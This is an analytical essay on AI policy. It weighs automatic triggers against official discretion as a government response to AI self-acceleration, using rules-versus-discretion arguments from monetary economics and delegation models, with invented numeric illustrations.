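# Does uncertainty about the right remedy favor discretion over automatic triggers for AI self-acceleration?

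## What is the argument for discretion, and what does it assume?

AI self-acceleration happens when AI systems do enough AI research to speed up progress in AI, which speeds up the research again. Writers on computing have speculated about it since the 1960s. The companies that build the most capable AI systems are now working to automate their own research, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Governments can decide in advance what they will do if the acceleration begins, or they can leave the decision to whoever holds office at the time.

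### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in two steps. AI systems that are good at research add to the workforce that develops AI. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

Whether this speeds up or dies down depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose a company's AI systems do the work of 1,000 researchers, and in a year they produce successors that do the work of 2,000. The next doubling will probably take more research, since the easy discoveries come first. If it takes twice as much, the doubled workforce needs another year, and progress stays steady. If it takes three times as much, the workforce needs eighteen months, and progress slows. If it takes only one and a half times as much, the workforce needs nine months, the doubling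 after that takes less than seven, and progress accelerates.

Economists express the balance as a number, r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but stress that these rest on little data and simple models. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that last months could each hold the loop back. They define an "intelligence explosion" as years of progress squeezed into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for one, but that newer systems are probably close.

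Most figures on how far automation has gone come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026, and OpenAI reports 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday in its research organization. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects both figures. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously. Independent evidence is thinner. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models now improve on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, probably with help from the company's internal AI systems, but most of the decisive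 evidence in that assessment is redacted.

### What a rule can settle

A *trigger* is a measurable condition, set in advance, that calls for a government response when it is met. A trigger for self-acceleration might be based on the share of research contributions that AI systems make, or on how quickly training methods become more efficient. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire" for a related idea, an AI capability dangerous enough to call for strong and possibly costly precautions. It noted that most tripwires had so far come from AI companies, which explained little about how they chose them.

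A *remedy* is a measure meant to slow the acceleration, stop it or make it safe, such as a pause in training or a cap on computing power. Some remedies are forms of *pacing*, which deliberately limits the speed of automated AI research without necessarily stopping it. A *rule* is a commitment made before the event that settles whether to act, what to do, or both. *Discretion* leaves officials free to decide whether to act and how once the event occurs.

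Much of the dispute depends on how much a rule leaves officials to decide. A rule can fix when they must respond, whether they must act, and what they must do. Suppose a legislature picks as its trigger the day on which AI systems lead half of the research at any one company. The law could fix only the timing, by requiring the regulator to investigate and publish a report within two weeks but leaving it free to take no further action. It could also require the regulator to restrict the company's automated research but let the regulator choose how. Or it could leave officials nothing to decide, by halving the company's computing power for automated research on the day the trigger fires.

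In the reverse combination, a government draws up a detailed plan for a pause but lets a minister choose whether and when to use it. Pistillo and colleagues note that two bills in the US Congress would create emergency powers of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. An official who can choose whether to use such a power has discretion, however drastic the power is.

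### The argument for discretion

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rule fixed in advance helps only if its authors already know the right response.
2. Nobody yet knows what would stop AI self-acceleration or make it safe.
3. So a rule written now would not help, and officials should choose the response when the acceleration begins.

The claim that the right remedy is unknown has good support. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that explosive scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now. But the participants did not settle on any strong policy recommendations, and the report ends with a call for work on which options would be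 sufficient. A year later, Chan and colleagues offered a longer list of options, including limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, ways to pause particular research workloads, and isolated computer networks for testing automated researchers. They present these as measures to consider and do not claim that any would be enough.

The claim about rules is harder to assess because "response" can mean either the particular action officials take or their acting at all. Not knowing the right remedy is a reason against fixing the action in advance, since a mistaken rule can do more harm than having no rule. It may halt the wrong activity, hand the lead to a less careful company, or stay in force long after everyone sees that it fails. But not knowing the remedy is a much weaker reason against requiring officials to do something. A hospital can require a doctor to examine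 any patient whose pulse passes a set limit and leave the treatment to the doctor.

The conclusion also depends on assumptions that the premises leave out. Waiting helps only if enough uncertainty can be resolved for officials to know more when the acceleration begins than legislators know today. According to Toner and colleagues, participants who expected fast progress and participants who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view, so new data may not settle who is right. Their disagreement was about the course of automation, though, and bears only indirectly on whether a given remedy would work. Officials will also need the time, staff and legal powers to carry out what they decide. And they must want to use their discretion in the public interest, which is the assumption that critics of discretion attack.

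### The reply

The reply has the same form.

1. When self-acceleration begins, politics and the AI race will push officials toward doing nothing.
2. Discretion leaves those officials free to do nothing.
3. So discretion will in practice mean no response, and governments should bind themselves beforehand.

The reply is that decision-makers have an *inaction bias*, a systematic tendency to act later or more weakly than the public interest requires. One source of it would be *race pressure*, the incentive not to slow down because a rival company or country might gain. Economists call a related problem time inconsistency, where a plan that looks best today may no longer look best to the people who have to carry it out. Toner and colleagues expect competition to drive companies to automate as fast as they can, even where they dislike the effects. This is evidence about companies and doesn't show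 whether officials give way to the same pressure.

The reply overreaches by treating a tendency to act late or weakly as a certainty of never acting. In most fields of policy, a delay of a few weeks would hardly matter, but self-acceleration makes such delays more serious. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed within the range they cite and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. An official who spent five weeks consulting colleagues would face systems a year more advanced, by today's measure, than the ones that prompted the consultation. The faster progress accelerates, the closer acting late comes to not acting at all, so the reply is much weaker if acceleration is slow.

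The argument for automatic triggers also assumes that a rule would survive the pressures that keep officials from acting, and that a forced response would do more good than harm even when the right remedy is uncertain.

The premises of both arguments can be true together, since nobody may know the right remedy and officials may also be prone to inaction. In that case, uncertainty about the remedy is a reason not to specify the response in advance, while the officials' bias is a reason to require some response. A single choice between "rules" and "discretion" is too coarse because it doesn't separate whether to act from what to do.

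### Who holds which view

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, come closest to the case for discretion. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization. They advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to build up the ability to regulate well later. Their case rests on four assumptions:

- AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did may well arrive within ten years.
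- Profound uncertainty exists about what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, and how society should handle them.
- A technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions that could provide the oversight take years to build.

The assumption about uncertainty broadens the claim that nobody knows the remedy, and Winter and Bullock support it with cases in which legislators guessed wrong. Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. The California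 case is more relevant to triggers because its threshold would have become outdated. A rule can set the wrong conditions for acting even if it prescribes the right action. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions.

Their plan calls for governments to prepare while they wait, by spending almost without limit on reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, tests of AI models, security at AI companies and hiring experts. They also warn that a government that puts off this work until the risks and benefits are unmistakable will probably start too late for a measured response. So by their own account, discretion is useful only to a government that has prepared for years.

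They don't reject triggers either. The flexible tools they recommend include "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs. They are cautious about emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish opponents. That worry is reasonable, but their concrete proposals concern information, testing, security and staff, and none of these lets an official halt a training run. Somebody would still have to create that power, possibly during the emergency. Somebody would also have to recognize when to act. In a shorter restatement of the strategy, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise everyone will agree on when regulation has become imperative.

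Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, shares the doubt about what governments know but draws a different conclusion. His early 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, opposes safety and security standards for automated AI research for now because he is skeptical that policymakers could design any well. He also expects advanced AI to change both what such standards can achieve and what they should aim for, which amounts to a bet that the uncertainty will shrink. He wants private expert bodies, under federal oversight, to verify that AI companies keep to their own published safety plans, much as auditors check company accounts, and does not propose leaving the response to officials. The essay does not discuss triggers, so it supports the doubt about what governments know without taking a side on who should decide once acceleration begins.

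On the other side, the best-known proposal for automatic triggers comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors (2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper calls for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced fast and would relax if progress slowed. This design addresses disagreement about timing, because someone who expects slow progress gives up little by accepting a rule that would hardly bind if they were right. The paper adds that without such measures, companies, militaries and governments may cut corners on safety to gain a competitive edge, which is close to the opening premise of the reply.

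The proposed remedy is less rigid than the word "automatically" suggests. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Because the burden of proof falls on the developer, the government need not know beforehand how to make a system safe. The paper also calls for governments to "be prepared" to halt development in response to worrying capabilities, which leaves the decision to halt to their judgment. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes self-replication, large-scale persuasion and breaking into computer systems, but not automated AI research. A trigger for self-acceleration would extend the proposal to a case that the paper mentions but does not work out.

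Winter and Bengio have since co-written a paper with Chan and others (September 2026). It argues that an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence about benefits and risks emerges. It leaves open whether the evidence alone would activate the measures or an official would first have to judge it strong enough.

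## Is a rule useful only when the right response is known in advance?

The argument for discretion starts from the claim that a rule written in advance helps only if the people writing it already know the right response. Economists have debated versions of this claim, mostly about central banks. A central bank can follow a fixed rule for money supply growth or interest rates, or its officials can decide afresh at each meeting. The dispute was at least 150 years old when Stanley Fischer (1988), later vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, surveyed it in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*.

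### Why discretion cannot always match a rule

Fischer writes that until 1977, logic seemed to favor discretion over rules. If a rule would stabilize the economy, officials with discretion could do what it required and remain free to depart from it when circumstances changed, so discretion would be at least as good as any rule. On this view, a rule could only record a good decision in advance, so legislators who don't yet know what a good decision looks like couldn't write a useful one.

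Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this logic fails to account for people acting today on what they expect officials to do later. One of their examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses, but where the government would protect any that were built.

Suppose houses on the flood plain would be worth 10 to their owners, a flood would do 20 of damage, and the dams to prevent it would cost taxpayers 15. If people believed that the government would never build dams, nobody would settle there, because the damage would exceed the benefit. But once the houses stand, building the dams is the sensible choice, since 15 is less than 20. People foresee this and build their houses, the government builds the dams, and society ends up 5 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

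The officials in this story are competent and well-meaning, and they make the best decision they can at the time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004), in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, its explanation of the two economists' Nobel prize, stresses that the problem arises even when the government and its citizens want the same thing. It arises because people act on a guess about what officials will choose before the officials choose. By then, officials have no reason to consider how that guess affected what people did.

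A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's algebra shows when this matters. Let x be what people do today, p the policy that officials choose tomorrow, and S(x, p) the benefit to society. Tomorrow's officials take x as given and choose the p at which

∂S/∂p = 0.

A plan that officials could make binding today would also count the effect of the expected policy on x, and would choose the p at which

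∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp) = 0.

The extra term is zero if people ignore the expected policy (dx/dp = 0) or if small changes in their behavior make no difference to society (∂S/∂x = 0). In those cases the old argument holds, and officials with discretion can do everything a rule could do. Otherwise, a binding plan can achieve results that officials with discretion cannot.

### Companies that expect no response

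In the flood plain example, discretion leads to too much government action, but by the same reasoning it can also lead to too little. This reasoning applies to AI companies if their choices today depend on whether they expect the government to respond to self-acceleration.

Suppose a pause in automated research, once acceleration begins, would be worth 60 to society. The pause would cost 20 if the company had prepared for it, say by building a way to stop the automated research without shutting down its other systems, and 100 if it had not. Preparation costs 10. An official with discretion who faces an unprepared company compares 60 with 100 and rightly lets the research continue. The company can predict this, so it saves the 10 and makes itself too expensive to pause. If the company were certain that the pause would come anyway, and it bore more than an eighth of the pause's cost, it would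 save money by preparing, and society would gain 60 at a total cost of 30.

The official in this example weighs costs and benefits correctly and still does nothing, because the company expected this and arranged its affairs accordingly. So discretion can lead to inaction even when officials have no bias toward it, haven't been captured by a lobby, and aren't afraid of a rival country. The reply to the argument for discretion didn't claim this.

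In the example, the government knows that a pause is the right response, but the company would have a reason to prepare even if it only expected some restriction that would hurt more if it were unprepared. A rule that required officials to restrict automated research but let them choose how would still give the company that reason. It would be weaker, though, because a company that can't tell whether to expect a pause, a cap on computing power or an isolated network will prepare less well for each.

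Companies' expectations can also work against the government. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies in the 1970s were holding back investment in new sources because they expected price controls. AI companies that expected a harsh response might hide how much of their research they had automated, move it abroad, or rush to advance as far as possible before the trigger fired. And if companies don't believe the government will follow its rule, they won't prepare. The government must then either break the rule or carry out a pause with losses of 100 and gains of 60.

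Fischer was not convinced that the 1977 result settled the matter. He pointed out that governments constantly face such temptations and mostly resist them. A government could impose a surprise tax on any factory once it is built, since the owner can no longer move it, yet such taxes are rare. Central banks in Germany, Japan and Switzerland kept inflation low while they had discretion. One explanation is that a government that breaks its word gains once but damages its reputation, and is then worse off for years because nobody believes its promises.

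Reputation is a poor substitute for a rule when the event happens only once. In the simplest model that Fischer describes, reputation works only if the game has no last round. In a last round, the government has no future trust to lose, so it does whatever suits it then. Everyone foresees this, so its promise in the previous round is not credible either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Central banks set interest rates several times a year, but a government may face AI self-acceleration only once, so its promise to respond would have no record behind it.

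Fischer also extends the model to include a disturbance that officials can see when it arrives but that nobody could have described in the rule. Discretion then absorbs the disturbance better, while the rule better prevents the problem of expectations. Which is better overall depends on the size of the two effects, which economists try to weigh using models of delegation. Kydland and Prescott therefore showed that discretion cannot always match a rule, but not that a rule is always better.

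### Ignorance as an argument for rules

Kydland and Prescott distinguished their argument from an older one by Milton Friedman, which rests on policymakers' ignorance. Friedman held that monetary policy works with "long and variable lags". If a central bank creates money to fight a recession, the money may not take effect until the next boom, and may make that boom worse. A central bank that can't predict the delay can destabilize the economy by trying to steady it, and Friedman believed the Federal Reserve had often done so. He therefore wanted the money supply to grow at a constant rate, whatever the state of the economy. He also thought such a rule would help the central bank resist political pressure and give the public a standard for judging the bank.

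Friedman thus argued that officials should give up their discretion because nobody knows the right response, the same reason others give for keeping it. Kydland and Prescott reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that until economists have a tested theory of booms and recessions, active stabilization may be dangerous, and constant money growth and constant tax rates are safer. Even with such a theory, they argued, policymakers should still follow rules because of the problem of expectations.

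Friedman's argument from ignorance counts against the premise that rules require knowing the right response, but it supports automatic triggers less than it seems to. Under his rule, the central bank carries on as before when something alarming happens, so there is no trigger. Applied to AI, the argument favors a policy that doesn't react to events. The simplest such policy is to leave AI research alone, but a standing limit on how fast computing power for automated research may grow, in force before and after any acceleration, would fit equally well.

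Choosing between the two requires a view about what happens when nobody intervenes. Friedman thought the economy would be reasonably stable if the central bank stopped disturbing it. In the feedback loop of automated research, by contrast, progress speeds up without intervention if the returns to research effort are above 1.

Friedman's own rule did badly because constant money growth steadies the economy only if the speed at which money changes hands is fairly steady, and it wasn't. Fischer calls this the strongest argument against the rule. Jefferson, then vice chair of the Federal Reserve, concludes in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking* (2024) that history proved Friedman right about the importance of uncertainty, but that his money-growth rule fared less well. Any rule written in ignorance, including an automatic trigger, still depends on some relationship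 staying stable, and whoever writes the rule can pick the wrong one. The California bill that tied its coverage to training costs of $100 million carried the same risk.

### Rules that adapt

Later advocates of rules proposed policies that respond to events. The best-known example is the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate according to inflation and economic output. The formula requires an estimate of the natural rate of interest, which neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Nobody can observe that rate directly. The classic version assumes it is 2%. If the true figure is lower, the rule keeps interest rates too high year after year.

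*The Case Against the Case Against Monetary Rules* (Orphanides, 2017) argues that defenders of discretion are wrong to count this uncertainty in their favor. Officials with discretion don't know the natural rate either. Uncertainty also makes their mistakes harder to detect, because outsiders can't tell a sensible departure from a bad one. And the problem of expectations remains whether or not anyone understands the economy. Orphanides proposes that the central bank test candidate rules under many assumptions about how the economy works, choose one that does reasonably well under all of them, publish it, and review it every year.

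*Monetary Policy under Uncertainty* (Bernanke 2007), a speech Bernanke gave as chair of the Federal Reserve, describes research that tests simple rules in several rival models of the economy to find one that performs acceptably in all of them, even if it is not the best in any. This is the most direct answer to the claim that a rule requires knowing the right response, because the method is designed for cases where the models disagree about what that response is.

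Analysts of AI could roughly copy this method by simulating a proposed trigger and response with returns to research effort of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.9. They could then check whether the rule causes only tolerable harm in the slow case and does enough good in the fast one. But monetary economists had decades of data with which to build and discard models, while the existing estimates for AI research rest on little data. A rule that works in all three simulations may still fail in practice if the models are bad.

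Fischer made the case for discretion in 2017, when he was vice chair of the Federal Reserve. In *Committee Decisions and Monetary Policy Rules*, he accepts that officials should consult rules as a benchmark but not that they should obey them. The natural rate of interest apparently fell after the 2008 financial crisis, and nobody had anticipated the fall. He says that relying on a single rule "implies that the truth has been found", although central banks have changed their basic approach several times within living memory. A committee can also pool information that no formula contains. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks bring reports from local businesses, which may reveal a change before it shows up in the statistics. When Fischer was the sole decision-maker at the Bank of Israel, talking to his advisers sometimes changed his mind.

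Fischer and Orphanides differ least over whether rules should change. Orphanides wants a yearly review, and cites Fischer's own advice from decades earlier that a monetary rule should include procedures for its amendment. Fischer objects that a frequently revised rule should not be called a rule. For interest rates, a yearly review does differ from making a fresh decision at every meeting, because most changes in the structure of an economy take much longer than a year. With AI self-acceleration, a year might be far too long to wait. If progress sped up tenfold within eighteen months of full automation, a rule due for review after twelve months could be out of date well before the review. An adaptable rule for AI would have to adjust to measurements as they came in, as some fisheries do when they tie catch limits to the latest estimate of the fish stock.

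Fischer's case for committees also depends on the members having information to pool. The Federal Reserve has twelve regional banks with contacts in every part of the economy. A few companies hold most of the knowledge about automated AI research, so a government committee could pool only what those companies disclosed or what outside testers found.

### How uncertainty changes the dose

Brainard's (1967) *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* bears on what a rule should prescribe when the right response is uncertain and will stay uncertain. It shows that uncertainty about a measure's effect changes how much of the measure to use. The result is simple enough to derive here.

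Let G be the gap that officials want to close, such as the difference between the present pace of AI research and a safe one. Let P be the dose of the measure. Each unit of the dose closes an uncertain amount of the gap, with mean m and variance s². If the harm grows with the square of the remaining gap, the expected harm is

(G − mP)² + s²P².

The squared gap that remains on average makes up the left-hand part. The rest is the risk that the measure itself adds, which grows with the dose. The total is smallest at

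P = Gm / (m² + s²).

With m = 1 and no uncertainty, the best dose is G, which closes the gap exactly. The best dose falls to 0.8G when s = 0.5 and to 0.5G when s = 1. The last case arises, for example, if a unit of the measure has an even chance of closing two units of the gap or none. A full dose of G then either does nothing or overshoots by G, which in this model is as bad as doing nothing. A half dose either closes the gap exactly or leaves it unchanged, so the expected harm is half of what it would be under inaction, even though nobody knows whether the measure works.

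The result of the calculation doesn't depend on who performs it or when. A legislator who knows only m and s would write 0.5G into the statute, and an official who still knows only m and s when the trigger fires would also choose 0.5G. Uncertainty that never resolves is therefore a reason to change the rule, usually by making it milder, but not to move the decision from the legislator to the official.

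The official does better only by learning something before acting. If the official learns that each unit closes two units of the gap, a dose of 0.5G is right. If the measure turns out to do nothing, the money and political effort can go to something else. The case for discretion therefore depends on *resolvable uncertainty*, the part of today's uncertainty about the remedy that will be settled by the time the trigger fires. The fact that nobody knows the remedy today doesn't show how large that part is.

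Under Brainard's formula, if a measure is as likely to backfire as to help, m is zero and so is the best dose. Someone who thinks a pause is as likely to hand the lead to a reckless rival as to reduce the danger can therefore accept the formula and still want the rule to prescribe nothing. The formula also assumes that a small dose brings a small risk. Fischer notes in his 1988 survey that complete inaction could be best if the act of intervening itself adds uncertainty, regardless of the intervention's size. A first emergency order against an AI company might add such uncertainty by setting off lawsuits and a rush to move research abroad.

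In other cases uncertainty calls for a stronger response. Bernanke cites research in which officials who don't know how persistent inflation will be should react more strongly than they would under certainty, because inflation is hard to bring down once it takes hold. Trying to limit the worst outcome can also call for stronger action, and Jefferson adds that it often does when officials can't assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

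Jefferson contrasts two situations. In the late 1990s, the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, suspected that productivity was rising and persuaded his colleagues to wait "one more meeting" before raising interest rates. Inflation fell, and waiting turned out to be the right choice. In a crisis, Jefferson thinks a promise to do whatever it takes will probably work better than a promise of cautious steps. Self-acceleration is more like the crisis if the damage from waiting compounds. But central bankers know which direction a change in interest rates will push the economy, and nobody has shown this for any remedy against self-acceleration.

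### Rare events and the cost of deciding late

The best support for the premise comes from law. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow, compares the effort of working out what the law requires before people act with the effort of doing so afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, which lawmakers work out in advance. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a *standard*, which drivers, the police and the courts have to interpret in each case. The speed limit takes more effort to design, because somebody must study roads and accidents first, but less to apply, so it is worthwhile when the same situation comes up thousands of times. For rare or very varied situations, a standard takes less effort overall, because legislators don't have to work out answers that few people will ever need.

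Self-acceleration may happen once or never, and the first case may look nothing like what planners imagined. By Kaplow's reasoning, that makes it a poor candidate for a detailed rule. Suppose that working out a response in advance takes 100 units of effort and applying it takes 5, while working one out when the trigger fires takes 60. For a single event, the rule takes 105 units and discretion takes 60. The rule would take less effort in total only if there were at least two such events. Rarity is therefore a better argument for discretion than ignorance of the remedy, since it would hold even if careful study could find the right response.

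The comparison changes when delay causes harm. A court can take a year over a speeding case without making the speeding worse, but an acceleration continues while officials deliberate. If this delay adds 70 to the cost of discretion, the total rises from 60 to 130, which is more than the rule's 105 even for an event that happens only once.

But the trigger may never fire, and then the advance work is wasted. If the odds of its firing are even, the expected cost is 65 for discretion and 102.5 for the rule, because the 100 is spent whether or not the trigger fires. Delay would have to cost at least 145 for the rule to have the lower expected cost. Kaplow's argument should persuade someone who considers self-acceleration unlikely or expects it to be slow, but not someone who expects it to come soon and be fast.

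The Federal Reserve's record in 2008 suggests that officials with discretion can move quickly. Jefferson recounts that it cut its main interest rate by three-quarters of a percentage point at an unscheduled meeting that January, paused its cuts by June because inflation was rising, and then cut the rate effectively to zero after the crisis worsened in September. No rule required these changes, but it already had the legal power, the staff, the data and a tool it had used for decades.

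Giving AI regulators the same advantages would require much of the advance work that discretion is meant to avoid in Kaplow's argument. Winter and Bullock accept this when they call for years of preparation. Leaving the decision open therefore saves less work than it seems to, because skipping the preparation helps only until officials have to use their discretion.

Kaplow's cost comparison also applies mainly to the content of a response. Legislators need a long study to decide how much computing power a company may use during an acceleration, but far less study to require that a regulator impose some restriction within two weeks. The rarity of the event is therefore a much weaker objection to deciding in advance that officials must act than to deciding in advance what they must do.

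## How much uncertainty justifies how much discretion?

When a trigger fires, officials may know more about the right response than legislators do today, but they may also want to do too little. Economists analyze this tradeoff with the *delegation model*, which Bengt Holmström introduced in 1977.

### The delegation model

In the model, a *principal* (here, a legislature) hands a decision to an *agent* (an official). When the time comes, the official will know more than the legislature but want something slightly different. The legislature can't pay the official a bonus for choosing well, so it can only decide beforehand which responses to permit. Permitting only one is a fixed rule, permitting all of them is full discretion, and most of the interesting cases lie in between.

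Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, explain that society should bind a government completely if it tends to overspend but has no private information, and leave it free if it has private information but no bias toward overspending. When a government has both, society must trade off limiting overspending against letting the government act on what it knows. In practice, eighty countries had fiscal rules in 2009, up from seven in 1990, and most of those rules set a limit on deficits or debt and left the government free to choose within it.

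Holmström proved that a principal does best to permit an unbroken range of choices when every circumstance within some range is equally likely, harm grows with the square of the error, and the agent's bias is the same in every circumstance. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) lists these three assumptions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives more general conditions and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

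The model closest to the dispute about triggers concerns saving for retirement. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) study people who know that they will want to spend too much but don't yet know how much they will need to spend. They prove that if there is an upper limit to what people might need, the best arrangement includes a minimum level of savings. An official who responds too weakly is like a saver who saves too little, so the counterpart of minimum savings is a *minimum response*, which officials may exceed but not undercut.

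### A minimum response in numbers

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. The strength of the government's response runs from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (halting all automated AI research). When the legislature writes the law, it knows only that the right strength lies between 2 and 8, with every value equally likely. The loss is the square of the error, so a response that misses by 2 is four times as bad as one that misses by 1. When the trigger fires, the official learns the right strength and then chooses a response that is b points too weak.

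A fixed response of 5 is the best the legislature can do without the official. Its average loss is the variance of the right strength, which for a range of 6 is 6²/12 = 3. An official with full discretion always misses by b and so loses b². Discretion therefore beats the fixed rule if b is less than √3, or about 1.73.

A minimum response does better than either. The legislature should set it at the average right strength in the cases where the minimum would change the official's choice. With b = 1, a minimum of 3 changes that choice whenever the right strength is below 4. In those cases the right strength runs from 2 to 4 and averages 3, so 3 is the best minimum.

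In general, the best minimum is 2 + b. It binds when the right strength is between 2 and 2 + 2b, which happens in a share b/3 of all cases. The average loss is b²/3 in those cases and b² in the rest, so the total is

(b/3)(b²/3) + (1 − b/3)b² = b² − (2/9)b³.

| Official's bias (b) | Loss with a fixed response of 5 | Loss with full discretion | Best minimum | Loss with that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
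| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.22 |

With a bias of 2, full discretion is worse than the fixed rule, but discretion with a minimum of 4 is still better. With a bias of 3, the minimum rises to 5 and the official would never choose to exceed it, so it becomes the fixed rule. Jain and Roy (2026) find the same pattern in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, which models a manager who advises headquarters. Limiting the manager's discretion works well when the conflict of interest is small, but a large conflict is a reason to take the discretion away.

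The minimum sometimes forces the official to overreact. If the right strength is 2, an official with a bias of 1 would choose 1 if free to do so, but must choose 3. The legislature accepts this because the same minimum corrects other choices that would have been too weak. Amador and colleagues explain why some minimum is always worthwhile. Some responses are always too weak, which in this example means those below 2. Forbidding them does no harm, and the legislature gains by setting the minimum slightly higher than that.

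Whether the legislature needs anything besides a minimum depends on how likely the different strengths are. If the likelihood changes abruptly from one strength to the next, the legislature can gain by also forbidding some responses in the middle. Amador and colleagues show that when the bias is small, a minimum alone is enough under almost any distribution.

### Only uncertainty that officials can resolve counts

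So far, the official always learns the right strength. Suppose instead that the official has a 50% chance of learning it and otherwise learns nothing. An official who learns nothing still has a best guess of 5 and chooses b points less. The average loss under discretion is then b² + 1.5, while the average loss under the fixed rule is still 3. The break-even bias falls from 1.73 to 1.22. If officials are sure to learn nothing, the average loss under discretion is b² + 3, so any bias makes the fixed rule better.

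The general condition is that discretion beats the fixed rule if

b² < resolvable variance,

where the resolvable variance is the part of today's variance that the official's information will remove. This makes resolvable uncertainty exact. Uncertainty that remains when the trigger fires adds the same amount to the loss on both sides and drops out of the comparison, in line with Brainard's result. An argument for discretion therefore has to show that what officials will learn is worth more than their bias costs.

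The best minimum is also higher when officials learn less. With a bias of 1 and an even chance that officials learn nothing, it rises from 3 to about 4.5. Officials who have learned nothing would choose 4 even though their own best guess is 5, and the higher minimum raises their choice to about 4.5.

How much officials learn depends partly on how much discretion the rule gives them. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent starts out as ignorant as the principal and must work to learn more. Discretion gives the agent a reason to do that work, since someone with little control over a decision gains little from studying it. A strict rule could discourage the learning that would have justified a looser one. This should matter less for officials overseeing AI than for a manager who can inspect her own factory, because AI companies hold the information and officials can't get it by effort alone.

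These results all require the legislature to assign probabilities to the possible strengths. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what a principal should do when it can't, and judge each rule by its worst case. On the scale used here, a fixed response of 5 can miss by 3, for a loss of 9, while discretion never loses more than b². The break-even bias therefore rises to 3, so a legislature that worries mainly about the worst case should tolerate much more bias than one that goes by average loss.

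Unless the principal chooses the permitted responses by lottery, no rule has a better worst case than both full discretion and the fixed response. But for any bias up to 3, a minimum of 2 + b has the same worst case as full discretion, so even a cautious legislature loses nothing by adding it. The minimum also does better on average if the strengths are equally likely. This result, too, assumes that the official learns the right strength.

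### When the kind of remedy is uncertain

The right kind of remedy may be as uncertain as the right strength. In another invented example, the legislature can choose between a training pause and a cap on computing power, which are equally likely to be right. The right one is worth 100 to society and the wrong one 20. When the trigger fires, officials can identify the right one 80% of the time.

If the legislature writes one remedy into the law, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If officials choose the remedy and act, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. But officials with discretion may not act, so the expected value of discretion is 84 multiplied by the probability that they do. Discretion beats the fixed remedy only if that probability is above 60/84, or about 71%.

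The less officials learn about the right remedy, the more likely they must be to act for discretion to be justified. A 60% chance of action would be enough if they could always identify the right remedy. If they could only guess, discretion would at best equal the fixed remedy, and only if they were certain to act.

The chance of action needed to justify discretion depends even more on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose the wrong remedy is worth −60 to society instead of 20. The fixed remedy is then worth only 20 on average, while officials who act can expect 68, so discretion wins if the chance that they act is above 29%. Defenders of discretion and defenders of automatic remedies have the most room to disagree about this harm. Someone who thinks almost any restriction would help a little should be willing to commit to one today, while someone who thinks the wrong restriction would put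 a reckless company in the lead should accept a considerable risk of inaction to avoid it.

The legislature could also require officials to act but let them choose the remedy. If officials comply in good faith, this approach is worth 84 in the first case and 68 in the second, more than a fixed remedy in either. If officials could also decide whether to act, and did so half the time, discretion would yield only 42 in the first case.

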